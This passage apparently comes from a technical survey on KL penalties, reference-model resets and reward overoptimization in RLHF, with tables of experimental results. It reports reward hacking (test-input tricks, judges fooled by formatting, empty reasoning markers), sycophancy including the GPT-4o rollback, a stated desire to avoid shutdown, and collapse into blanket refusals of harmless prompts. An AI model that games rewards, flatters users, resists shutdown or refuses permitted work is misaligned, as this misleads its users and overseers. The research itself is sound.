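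### Stopping a reward at a threshold

The last repair is to stop rewarding the policy beyond the point where further increases in reward make true quality fall. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this the proxy point.

In one study, researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic measures of text quality. When they trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell. The fall began while the KL divergence, as they measured it, was still below 2.

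In ordinary training, the developer fixes the weight on each reward, but in constrained training the weights change during the run. In one version, a reward's weight rises while the policy scores below a threshold on that reward and falls once the score passes it. Training otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model. The weight can fall to zero, which switches the reward off, or become negative, which pushes the score back down to the threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues report that constrained training improved quality.

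The thresholds now do much of what β did, and finding them takes a lot of training. The researchers trained several policies, measured quality along the way, and fitted a surface to the results. The best pair of thresholds differed from the two they found separately, because the rewards were correlated. Another version searches for thresholds during a single run, which takes less compute but still requires a trusted measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model and used a gold model to find the threshold. In real RLHF, people would usually have to do those quality checks.

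The changing weights also cause problems. That later version replaced the original method's smooth limit on the weights with simple clipping, because the smooth limit made the weights respond too slowly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual mathematical guarantees apply only on average, and that averaging the parameters of large models is not feasible. It instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost of harmful output exceeds a limit, so the developer must choose both the limit and the size of the penalty.

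A threshold on the average reward would not rule out the worthless response either. Suppose the threshold is one point above the reference model's average, and ordinary rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Reaching the threshold by improving ordinary responses takes a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats, while reaching it by giving the worthless response once in a thousand times takes 0.04 nats. Choosing the smallest KL divergence at which the average reaches the threshold would therefore lead to the worthless response, if training could find it.

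## Resetting, weakening or removing the reference model

A KL penalty usually compares the policy with the same reference model throughout a run, even after the policy has become much better than that model. In a long training run, the penalty can then pull the policy back towards worse answers. The main remedies are to lower β as training goes on, replace the reference model with a recent checkpoint, change the form of the constraint, or set β to zero.

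### How a fixed reference becomes a brake

Suppose the reference model solves a hard mathematics problem 1% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. The best-policy formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^5, or about 148, which raises the success rate to 60%. Raising it further would add more penalty than reward. On a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, the same β allows a success rate of 94%. The penalty therefore limits success most on the problems that the reference model was worst at.

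If the developer makes the 60% policy the new reference model, the penalty drops to zero, and the same β allows the odds to grow 148-fold again.

| Round | Reference model's success rate | Best policy's success rate | KL divergence from this round's reference (nats) | KL divergence from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 60% | 99.6% | 0.5 | 4.6 |

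A single round with β at 0.1 would also have led to 99.6%. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general rule by applying the best-policy formula repeatedly (∝ means "proportional to"):

π₁ ∝ π_ref · e^(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · e^(r/β) = π_ref · e^(2r/β)

πₙ ∝ π_ref · e^(nr/β) = π_ref · e^(r/(β/n))

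Running n rounds to convergence at coefficient β, with a reset between rounds, has the same optimum as one round at β/n. Resets therefore put no limit on the total distance from the original model, which depends on the number of rounds as well as β. The KL divergence in the training logs no longer measures that distance, because it restarts from zero at every reset.

Immediately after a reset, the KL penalty has no gradient because the policy and the reference model are identical. A developer who reset the reference after every update would therefore have almost no penalty.

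### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If the formula fully described real runs, resetting the reference model would be an indirect way of lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model as a proxy for true quality. They trained with GRPO and replaced the reference model every 200 updates. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

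| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model helped three of the four models a great deal. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resetting beat every fixed β the researchers tried. They also tried keeping the original reference model and using β/i in round i, which gives the same optimum as resetting in every round. This schedule beat a constant β but did worse than resetting.

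Another experiment compared training at a fixed β of 0.06 with training at a β of 0.3 with resets, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. After 1,200 updates, the two policies had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the best-policy formula predicts, but the policy trained with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. Since the formula predicts the same policy in both cases, the difference must come from how training approaches that policy.

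Ackermann and colleagues varied the number of updates before each reset, with 1,500 updates in total, and found that longer rounds generally gave a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence. They settled on 200 updates per round because 400 made training too expensive. By their account, ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reasoning runs, instead reset the reference when the reward stagnated, to stop the KL term from overwhelming the reward. In Ackermann and colleagues' own runs, the most useful part of a round came after the reward had levelled off.

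### Why flat regions may be safer

The proposed explanation is based on how sensitive the proxy reward is to small changes in the policy's weights. A slight change lowers the reward a lot at a sharp peak but hardly at all at a flat one. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model is often wrong at sharp peaks, because two responses that mean nearly the same thing should get nearly the same score.

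They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose a tenth of the policy's response pairs have true rewards within 0.5 of each other but proxy scores more than 3 apart. Under the standard preference formula, a labeler prefers the better response in these pairs at most 62% of the time, while the reward model predicts more than 95% for the response it scores higher. The reward model's average loss on preference labels must exceed the best possible loss by at least 2 × (0.95 − 0.62)² × 0.1, or about 0.02 nats.

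The training curves fit the argument. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the policy became less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's responses, so the next round started with a better training signal. Resetting holds the policy near the good region it has just found, which a weaker penalty towards the original model does not do.

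The correlation between these quantities doesn't prove that flatness caused the accuracy. The theory also assumes that actions are continuous and that the true reward changes smoothly with them, but changing one character in a mathematics answer can make it wrong. A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, where this method would not detect the error.

### Penalising the gradient directly

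If flatness is what matters, training can aim for it without a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Calculating that penalty's own gradient exactly would require second derivatives, so they approximate it:

1. Calculate the ordinary gradient of the loss, g₁.
2. Move the weights a small distance along g₁, in the direction that makes the reward worse.
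3. Calculate the gradient there, g₂, using the same responses.
4. Restore the weights and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/h.

Here h sets the size of the temporary move and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Where the reward surface is flat, g₁ and g₂ are nearly equal and the correction is close to zero. In the mathematics experiments both constants were 0.001, so the formula reduced to g₂ and the policy learned from the gradient at the slightly worse weights. The extra calculation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

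The method did well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and also judged the final models. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty and used early stopping.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
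| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets lost most of their advantage here. They did not clearly beat the fixed reference at any of the three model sizes, and they beat it in only one of three repeats of the whole pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters. The large gains on summarization may therefore depend on the task or on runs long enough to include several full rounds. The gradient penalty beat the fixed KL penalty in all three repeats, though resets beat the gradient penalty in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

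### Changing where the penalty applies

Another approach keeps the reference model but doesn't apply the penalty equally everywhere. In Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, the weight on each token's penalty depends on how certain the reference model is about that token:

weight = ((H_max − H) / H_max)^m

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and m is a constant. Suppose the vocabulary has 16 characters and the reference model divides its probability evenly between two of them. Its entropy is a quarter of the maximum, so with m = 10 the weight is (1 − 0.25)^10, or about 0.06. The policy can then move away from the reference model on that token with little penalty, but the penalty stays close to full strength where the reference model is confident.

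Vassoyan and colleagues taught an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few tokens where the model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. With an ordinary KL penalty, the policy often learned the right choice at these tokens but then returned to its starting probabilities. The weighted penalty fixed this and gave significantly higher accuracy. The test is tiny by current standards, and the method does not help when the reference model is confidently wrong.

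The penalty can also vary by prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, start from a different goal, which is to maximise the chance that at least one of k responses succeeds. They prove that for rewards of 0 or 1, the best policy is the same as in ordinary training with this coefficient for each prompt:

β for the prompt = β / (k(1 − p)^(k−1))

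Here p is the best policy's success rate on the prompt. With k at 4, a prompt with a 90% success rate gets a coefficient 250 times the original β, while one with a 10% success rate gets about a third of it. The penalty therefore stops the policy from perfecting its answers to easy problems and constrains it less on hard ones, roughly the opposite of the brake in the first example. Before training, the developer has to estimate how often the reference model solves each prompt, and Matrenok and colleagues calculate p from that estimate. Their method matched an existing one that needs several responses per prompt, while using a fraction of the responses.

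### Dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards

Many developers of reasoning models have set β to zero. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, helped to establish the practice. It argues briefly that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

The system's results don't test that claim. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 30% for a plain GRPO baseline. But the published breakdown attributes the gain to changes in clipping, prompt selection, loss averaging and the treatment of overlong answers. It doesn't separately measure the effect of removing the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, then followed *DAPO* in removing the term, much as earlier projects had copied values of β.

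*Magistral* (2025), on the reasoning models of the French company Mistral, adds a practical reason for removing the reference model. The developers reported that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that they could not justify the computing power needed to keep a copy of the reference model. For a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight, the copy takes 64 gigabytes of memory, and it has to process every response. But if the policy diverges regardless, the penalty must have been weak. A penalty that weak is a poor use of memory, but its failure doesn't show what a stronger one would have done.

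Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most careful argument for removing the KL term in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without its length and standard-deviation scaling. They argue that the term can be removed because a rule-based check of the final answer, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. They use β = 0 throughout, so they don't measure the term's effect.

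Direct comparisons are scarce and come from smaller projects. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β values of 0.001 and 0.04. The weaker penalty raised accuracy from 53.9% to 56.3% on classification and from 63.6% to 65.8% on questions about images, but lowered it slightly on a knowledge test. Surprisingly, training was less stable with the stronger penalty, and for part of that run the model wrote long and often nonsensical responses.

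In machine translation, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that removing the KL penalty let responses grow longer as training continued. Most of the improvement in translation quality came before this growth, with or without the penalty. In these experiments, the penalty mainly limited how much the model wrote before translating.

Some developers have kept the penalty. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a β of 0.001 and a periodically replaced reference model, which made the effective penalty even weaker than the β alone would suggest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept a KL term and corrected its gradient. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the penalty, and Kimi K2 was trained with it.

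### Does a checked answer make the penalty unnecessary?

Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument depends on the check being right. Suppose a program can pass its tests either by solving the problem or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. The reference model solves the problem properly 10% of the time and uses the trick once in 10,000 attempts. Both earn a reward of 1, so under any positive β the best policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model, and the trick accounts for about 0.1% of passing programs. With β at zero, a policy that always uses the trick earns the same reward as one that always solves the problem properly, so the objective doesn't favour either.

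On a harder problem the penalty gives no such protection. If the reference model finds a proper solution only once in 100,000 attempts, the trick is ten times as common as a proper solution, and about 91% of the best policy's passing programs use it. A KL penalty helps against a flawed test only when the reference model exploits the flaw much less often than it solves the problem properly.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows how much depends on the checker. They trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first with a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. They then replaced the rule with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. These are the true accuracies on test problems:

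| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model almost stopped solving problems without the penalty. The researchers saw models fool the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. The 1.5-billion-parameter results come from single runs, and the researchers had not tuned β for this task, but a fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is too large for either to explain. The case for dropping the penalty doesn't extend to the judge, because a judge that can see the right answer is still a learned reward.

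Even exact rules can reward the wrong behavior when their scores are added together. In the GSM8K runs, formatting was worth up to 3 points and correctness up to 2, so a well-formatted wrong answer could score higher than a badly formatted right one. Without a KL penalty, the smaller model optimized too much for formatting. Adding the penalty lowered that model's accuracy further.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model that answers questions about video. A format rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, but it sometimes wrote nothing between them. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses just repeated the markers.

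In the same project, training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. A β this small hardly changes the optimum, because it still allows the odds of a correct answer to grow by a factor of e^10,000, so the penalty must have helped by keeping training stable along the way. If the project used GRPO's usual k3 estimator, one possible reason is that the estimator's pull towards tokens the policy has almost stopped producing has no upper limit, so it can be strong even when β is tiny.

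### Anchor samples from the reference model

A correct check also doesn't guarantee that what the policy learns will work on new problems. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO until its AIME score peaked. When they continued training without a penalty, the reward on training problems kept rising while the AIME score fell.

They then repeated the continuation with a KL penalty, using the peak checkpoint as the reference model. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1.0 it prevented the decline, but the model also stopped improving. Performance deteriorated rapidly when the original base model was the reference, which is direct evidence that the penalty limits how far a model can move from its reference.

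Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by three methods with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy comes to use the first 99.8% of the time and the others 0.1% each. The ordinary KL divergence is only 0.5 nats, although the policy has almost stopped using two of the methods. With the two models swapped, it is 1.9 nats. In their runs, raising β reduced the ordinary divergence sharply and the swapped one much more slowly.

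This explanation doesn't fully fit their main runs, which put k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos showed that this penalty follows the gradient of the swapped divergence, at least token by token. Runs with k2, which follows the gradient of the ordinary divergence, behaved the same way. A more likely cause is that both penalties act only on text the policy still writes. Once the policy no longer starts a particular method, they have few chances to protect that method's later steps.

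ARMOR addresses this by training on text from the reference model. In the group of responses for each problem, one comes from the reference model, called an anchor, and the rest come from the policy. Anchors have to be correct, because incorrect ones drove the policy away from the reference model and made training less stable.

The second part of the method removes the KL term and calculates the clipping ratio for a mixture of the two models, with weight α on the policy. For a token that did better than expected, the highest probability at which the reward still pushes upwards becomes:

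(1 + ε)π_old + ε · ((1 − α)/α) · π_ref

Suppose ε is 0.2, α is 0.8, and a token has probability 0.01 under the old policy and 0.2 under the reference model. Ordinary clipping takes effect once the token's probability rises to 0.012, while ARMOR lets it rise to 0.022. The policy can therefore recover a neglected step faster if the reference model still uses it. The reference model can also be reset periodically.

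Huang and colleagues report that anchors alone stopped the decline and that the full method kept improving the model. However, the algorithm discards the hardest problems, those for which the reference model produces no correct response, so the policy can't learn from them until a reset supplies a reference model that sometimes solves them.

### Making the constraint depend on the response

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference model to edit the policy's answers. The policy answers a question, and the reference model receives both the question and the answer, with instructions to fix errors and copy everything else word for word. If the edited version gets a higher reward than the original, an extra term trains the policy to produce it. A good answer comes back unchanged and creates no constraint, even if the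 reference model would have been unlikely to write it without seeing it first.

They compared the editor with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogue and on programming problems. With the KL penalty, KL divergence and reward both levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed, even on the programming problems, where the reward came from compilation and unit tests. With the editor, reward and KL divergence both kept rising.

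Ma and colleagues then added the editor to DAPO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. The model's average score on four Python benchmarks was 30.8% higher in relative terms than with DAPO alone. The comparison covers only one small model and doesn't account for the compute needed to generate a second response for every answer.

The editor also becomes less useful as the policy improves, because more of its edits make the answer worse and the reward filter discards them. The editor can repair incoherent text that scores badly, but the filter limits what it can do about reward hacking. If the policy has found a trick that the tests wrongly accept, an edit that removes the trick will usually lower the reward, so it won't be used in training.

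## How the two settings change a model's behaviour

Two policies trained on the same reward can behave differently because one trained for longer or under a weaker KL penalty. The clearest evidence comes from checkpoints of a single run, which differ only in the amount of training. A few studies vary the penalty coefficient β and keep the reward fixed. Many more compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, which shows the overall effect of training but not how much either setting contributed.

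### Stated opinions and sycophancy

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had language models write large sets of multiple-choice questions about opinions and goals. They gave these questions to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, at several points in RLHF training from zero to 1,000 steps. Models with more RLHF training expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. These answers to test questions don't show how a model would act if someone tried to shut it down.

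Perez and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. Each question opened with a short biography of a user, such as a political conservative, and the researchers counted how often the model chose the answer that user would favour. The largest models did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research.

The number of RLHF steps made little difference to how sycophantic the models were, so stopping those runs earlier would not have helped. Large models were already sycophantic before any RLHF, and smaller ones were much less so. The preference models used in training also tended to score sycophantic answers higher, so the reward did not discourage them.

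The later paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) partly supports this. It tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found that some forms of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic when this training began.

The choice of reward can strongly affect how a deployed model behaves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes this behaviour to several changes that it believes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

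OpenAI's account gives no KL coefficient or step count, so nobody outside the company can tell whether either setting contributed. A stronger penalty or a shorter run might have limited the damage, but it would also have limited whatever the update improved. OpenAI's offline evaluations and tests with users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

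### Instructions about bias

The most detailed checkpoint study concerns social bias. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They saved checkpoints at 50 and 100 RLHF steps, then every 100 steps up to 1,000. Every run used the same human feedback data.

One test asks questions that a stereotype seems to answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi through an app, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers asked each question on its own, with a request to avoid stereotypes, and with both that request and time to reason before answering.

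After 800 steps, the request reduced the 175-billion-parameter model's bias score by about 43%, and the request with reasoning by about 84%. More RLHF training lowered the score in all three conditions, most of all when the prompt contained only the request. The researchers suggest that RLHF makes models better at following instructions in general.

In another test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class. The researchers changed only the student's race and measured the difference in the probability that the model said yes. These results are for the 175-billion-parameter model:

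| Prompt | After 50 steps | Equal treatment reached | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Favoured white students | Never | Gap narrowed but remained |
| Instruction to ignore race | Favoured white students by 15 points | About 600 steps | Favoured Black students by 10 points at 1,000 steps |
| Instruction and reasoning | Favoured white students by about 5 points | About 200 steps | Increasingly favoured Black students |

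The same instruction therefore had opposite effects at different points in one run. A developer who wanted equal treatment would stop at about 200 steps for one prompt and 600 for another, and no checkpoint gave equal treatment on the plain question. Ganguli and colleagues note that some people might want a model to favour a historically disadvantaged group. But the model's instruction was to ignore race, and longer training eventually made it worse at following that instruction.

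The researchers compared only two racial groups and did not systematically test small changes in wording, which can greatly change a model's answers. They also concluded that models gain the ability to correct bias on request at about 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. The effect of training length doesn't depend on where the threshold lies, though in the admissions test it was largest in models above 22 billion parameters.

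### Harsh and formulaic answers in RLAIF

Training on AI feedback can go too far, much as training on human feedback can. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes models trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. A language model produces each harmlessness label by picking one of two responses based on a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful response.

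The researchers found that over-trained models could be too harsh when they answered harmful prompts. Some also added the same comforting phrases to most of their answers. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers attribute this to over-optimising the reward but don't say how many steps it took to appear.

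Their remedies changed the reward but not the length of the run. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and used 16 different principles across the labels. They also made the labels less confident. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more.

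The standard preference formula shows how strong this limit is. It converts each label into the difference in score that would produce it.

| Label for the preferred response | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |

Replacing a 99% label with a 60% one shrinks the implied reward difference about elevenfold, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 11 for that pair. The limit also gives the same 60% label to a response that the labelling model prefers with 70% confidence and one that it prefers with 99% confidence, so the policy gains less from making a mild refusal more emphatic. *Constitutional AI* reports the improvement as a qualitative impression and doesn't separate these two explanations.

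When the labelling model answered without reasoning first, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Training on those probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1, and they did not need to be limited.

The project also compared checkpoints, and the results depended on the measure. Crowdworkers compared responses from models trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and these models' harmlessness ratings fell in the later stages of training. But a separate model, which predicted how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, gave them steadily lower scores.

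The instructions to the crowdworkers probably explain the difference. The researchers had asked them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, and the researchers suspect that the models became more evasive with training. The older preference labels behind the reward had favoured evasiveness, so longer training kept rewarding a behaviour that the developers no longer wanted.

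### Does a stronger penalty preserve variety?

In the best-policy formula, a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so the policy should also keep more of the variety in that model's responses. The experimental results conflict on whether it does.

For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarize Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording, meaning and logic. At a β of 0.05, the RLHF policy's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, but logical variety hardly differed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This part of the study only compares models before and after reinforcement learning.

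Kirk and colleagues then trained policies with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher values gave less varied summaries of each post, and generally worse ones. The formula predicts the opposite, since a policy that stays very close to the supervised model should have nearly the same variety as that model. Something in the training process must have narrowed the responses, but they don't identify what. Their result covers one task and one model family.

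In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 produced the expected trade-off of more varied outputs and lower reward. Raising the sampling temperature during training also increased variety, but by less. The two β values are close together, while Kirk and colleagues covered a hundredfold range, so the relationship could change direction at other values. Differences in tasks and training code could also explain the conflicting results.

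Removing the penalty completely can be much worse. *SuperHF* (2023) trains a model by supervised learning on its own high-scoring responses, with a KL penalty in the loss. Without the penalty, the model learned to answer almost every hostile prompt with the same or nearly the same refusal, saying that the conversation violated community standards. It also refused some harmless prompts this way, including a question about how an ice cream machine works.

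The same project varied β in ordinary RLHF. A moderate penalty raised the average reward, even though the penalty is supposed to limit it. The average was −2.86 without a penalty, −1.85 at a β of 0.2, and −2.13 at 0.4. The researchers attribute the poor results at low values to unstable training.

### How a penalised policy can still collapse

Mode collapse is when a policy concentrates on a few kinds of response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal argument that a KL penalty prevents it. If the reference model gives every response some probability, then so does the best policy for any β above zero. But the proof rules out only a probability of exactly zero, so a response can still be so unlikely that it never appears in practice.

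GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In their view, the best policy under commonly used settings is itself narrow, so even a run that converges perfectly loses variety. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers equally often, and the reward model scores one at 1.0 and the other at 0.9.

| β | First answer | Second answer |
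|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

When β is 0.01 and one answer's reward is slightly higher than another's, the best policy almost never gives the lower-scoring answer, even though a user might not notice the difference between them. If the rewards are equal, the best policy gives the two answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so equal rewards don't restore variety either.

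Their remedy changes the reward. It picks one good response z as an anchor and gives every other good response y this reward:

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

The added term cancels the reference model's preference, so the best policy gives all the good responses equal probability. The method works at any β, but the developer has to choose the score above which a response counts as good. Because it treats all responses above that score as equally desirable, it suits a search for new molecules better than a question with one best answer.

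This argument concerns the best policy, but training can narrow a policy further before it reaches that point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to maximising average reward. Suppose a policy solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn a reward of 1. Because the policy samples A three times as often, training strengthens A three times as fast.

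A toy policy with one adjustable number for each outcome starts out producing A three times as often as B, and both count as successes. If it is trained without a KL penalty, in very small, exact gradient steps, then by the time it reaches 99% success it produces A about 95% of the time and B only 4%. At the original ratio, the shares would have been 74% and 25%. A KL penalty opposes this drift toward A, but only if it is strong enough for the length of the run.

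The paper's alternative divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. In the example, B would at first gain strength twice as fast as A, and the policy would end up using both equally. The KL penalty would no longer have to prevent collapse, and β would only set how far the policy leans towards the reference model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the policy can still settle on a single type of high-reward answer while the usual GRPO penalty limits its movement away from the reference model. Its related proposal is to train the policy to spread its probability across a group of good responses.

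Dymetman adds an explanation for models that cannot represent the ideal policy. Suppose the only options are a varied policy that succeeds 80% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 nat and a narrow one that always succeeds at 3 nats. Training favours the narrow policy whenever β is below 0.1. As β is lowered, training favours perfect success at almost any loss of variety, even when a more flexible model could have had both.

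### When the loss spreads to other prompts

Training on some prompts can also reduce variety on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted how many different final answers a model gave to mathematics questions over repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning reduced this number even on questions the model had not yet solved, where trying different answers would have been most useful. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. They compared trained models with the base model and did not vary β.

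*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) suggests how RL training could make a model more confident across contexts. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, or vector, and these vectors tend to point in similar directions. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, their average cosine similarity was 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Because of this similarity, when training rewards a token in one context, part of the update also makes that token more likely in other contexts. The policy mostly samples tokens it already favours, so these updates tend to increase its confidence everywhere. The paper's proof covers only one of the two components of each update.

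Researchers who study reasoning call this concentration "sharpening". They often measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A sharpened model does better than the original on a single attempt, but it may solve fewer problems when both get many attempts.

The per-prompt β of Matrenok and colleagues targets pass@k to control this. With it, the best policy's success rate p satisfies:

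k(1 − p)^(k−1) = β log( p(1 − p_ref) / (p_ref(1 − p)) )

Here p_ref is the reference model's success rate. With β at 0.1, the equation gives these targets:

| Reference model's success rate | Target with k = 1 | Target with k = 4 | Chance that one of four attempts succeeds, with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 72% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 51% | 94% |

Ordinary training keeps pushing the success rate on the easier problem towards 100%. Training for four attempts stops at 72%, because four attempts at that rate almost always include a success. Within each prompt, the formula still keeps correct methods in the reference model's proportions, so it does not directly make correct answers more varied. The benefit of training for four attempts must come from devoting less training to problems the model already solves, and from smaller side effects on other problems.

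Matrenok and colleagues report that they could directly control sharpening in mathematics and programming by changing k. A developer whose users will see only one answer may prefer the sharpened model. A higher k is much easier to justify when users can generate many answers and check them, for example by running a program's tests.

### Length and calibration

Few studies isolate the effect of β or training time on response length. In the clearest case, the machine-translation project *MT-R1-Zero*, responses grew longer over training once the developers removed the KL penalty. Kirk and colleagues observe that RLHF models tend to write longer responses than other models, but they do not report length at different values of β.

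Length also makes variety harder to measure. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between their supervised and RLHF models on general instructions. They suspect their measures, which suit texts of about a sentence, don't work well on longer answers.

The pronoun test by Ganguli and colleagues gives some evidence of how calibration changes across checkpoints. They asked a model to fill in a pronoun for a worker such as a nurse, and told it what percentage of the time to choose a female one. After 50 steps, the 175-billion-parameter model's probabilities matched the requested percentages well. With more training, models tended to put all their probability on one pronoun, which made it impossible to match a request such as 70%. The researchers attribute this change to the lower entropy that comes with long RLHF training. The change also made their results at later checkpoints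 noisier.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

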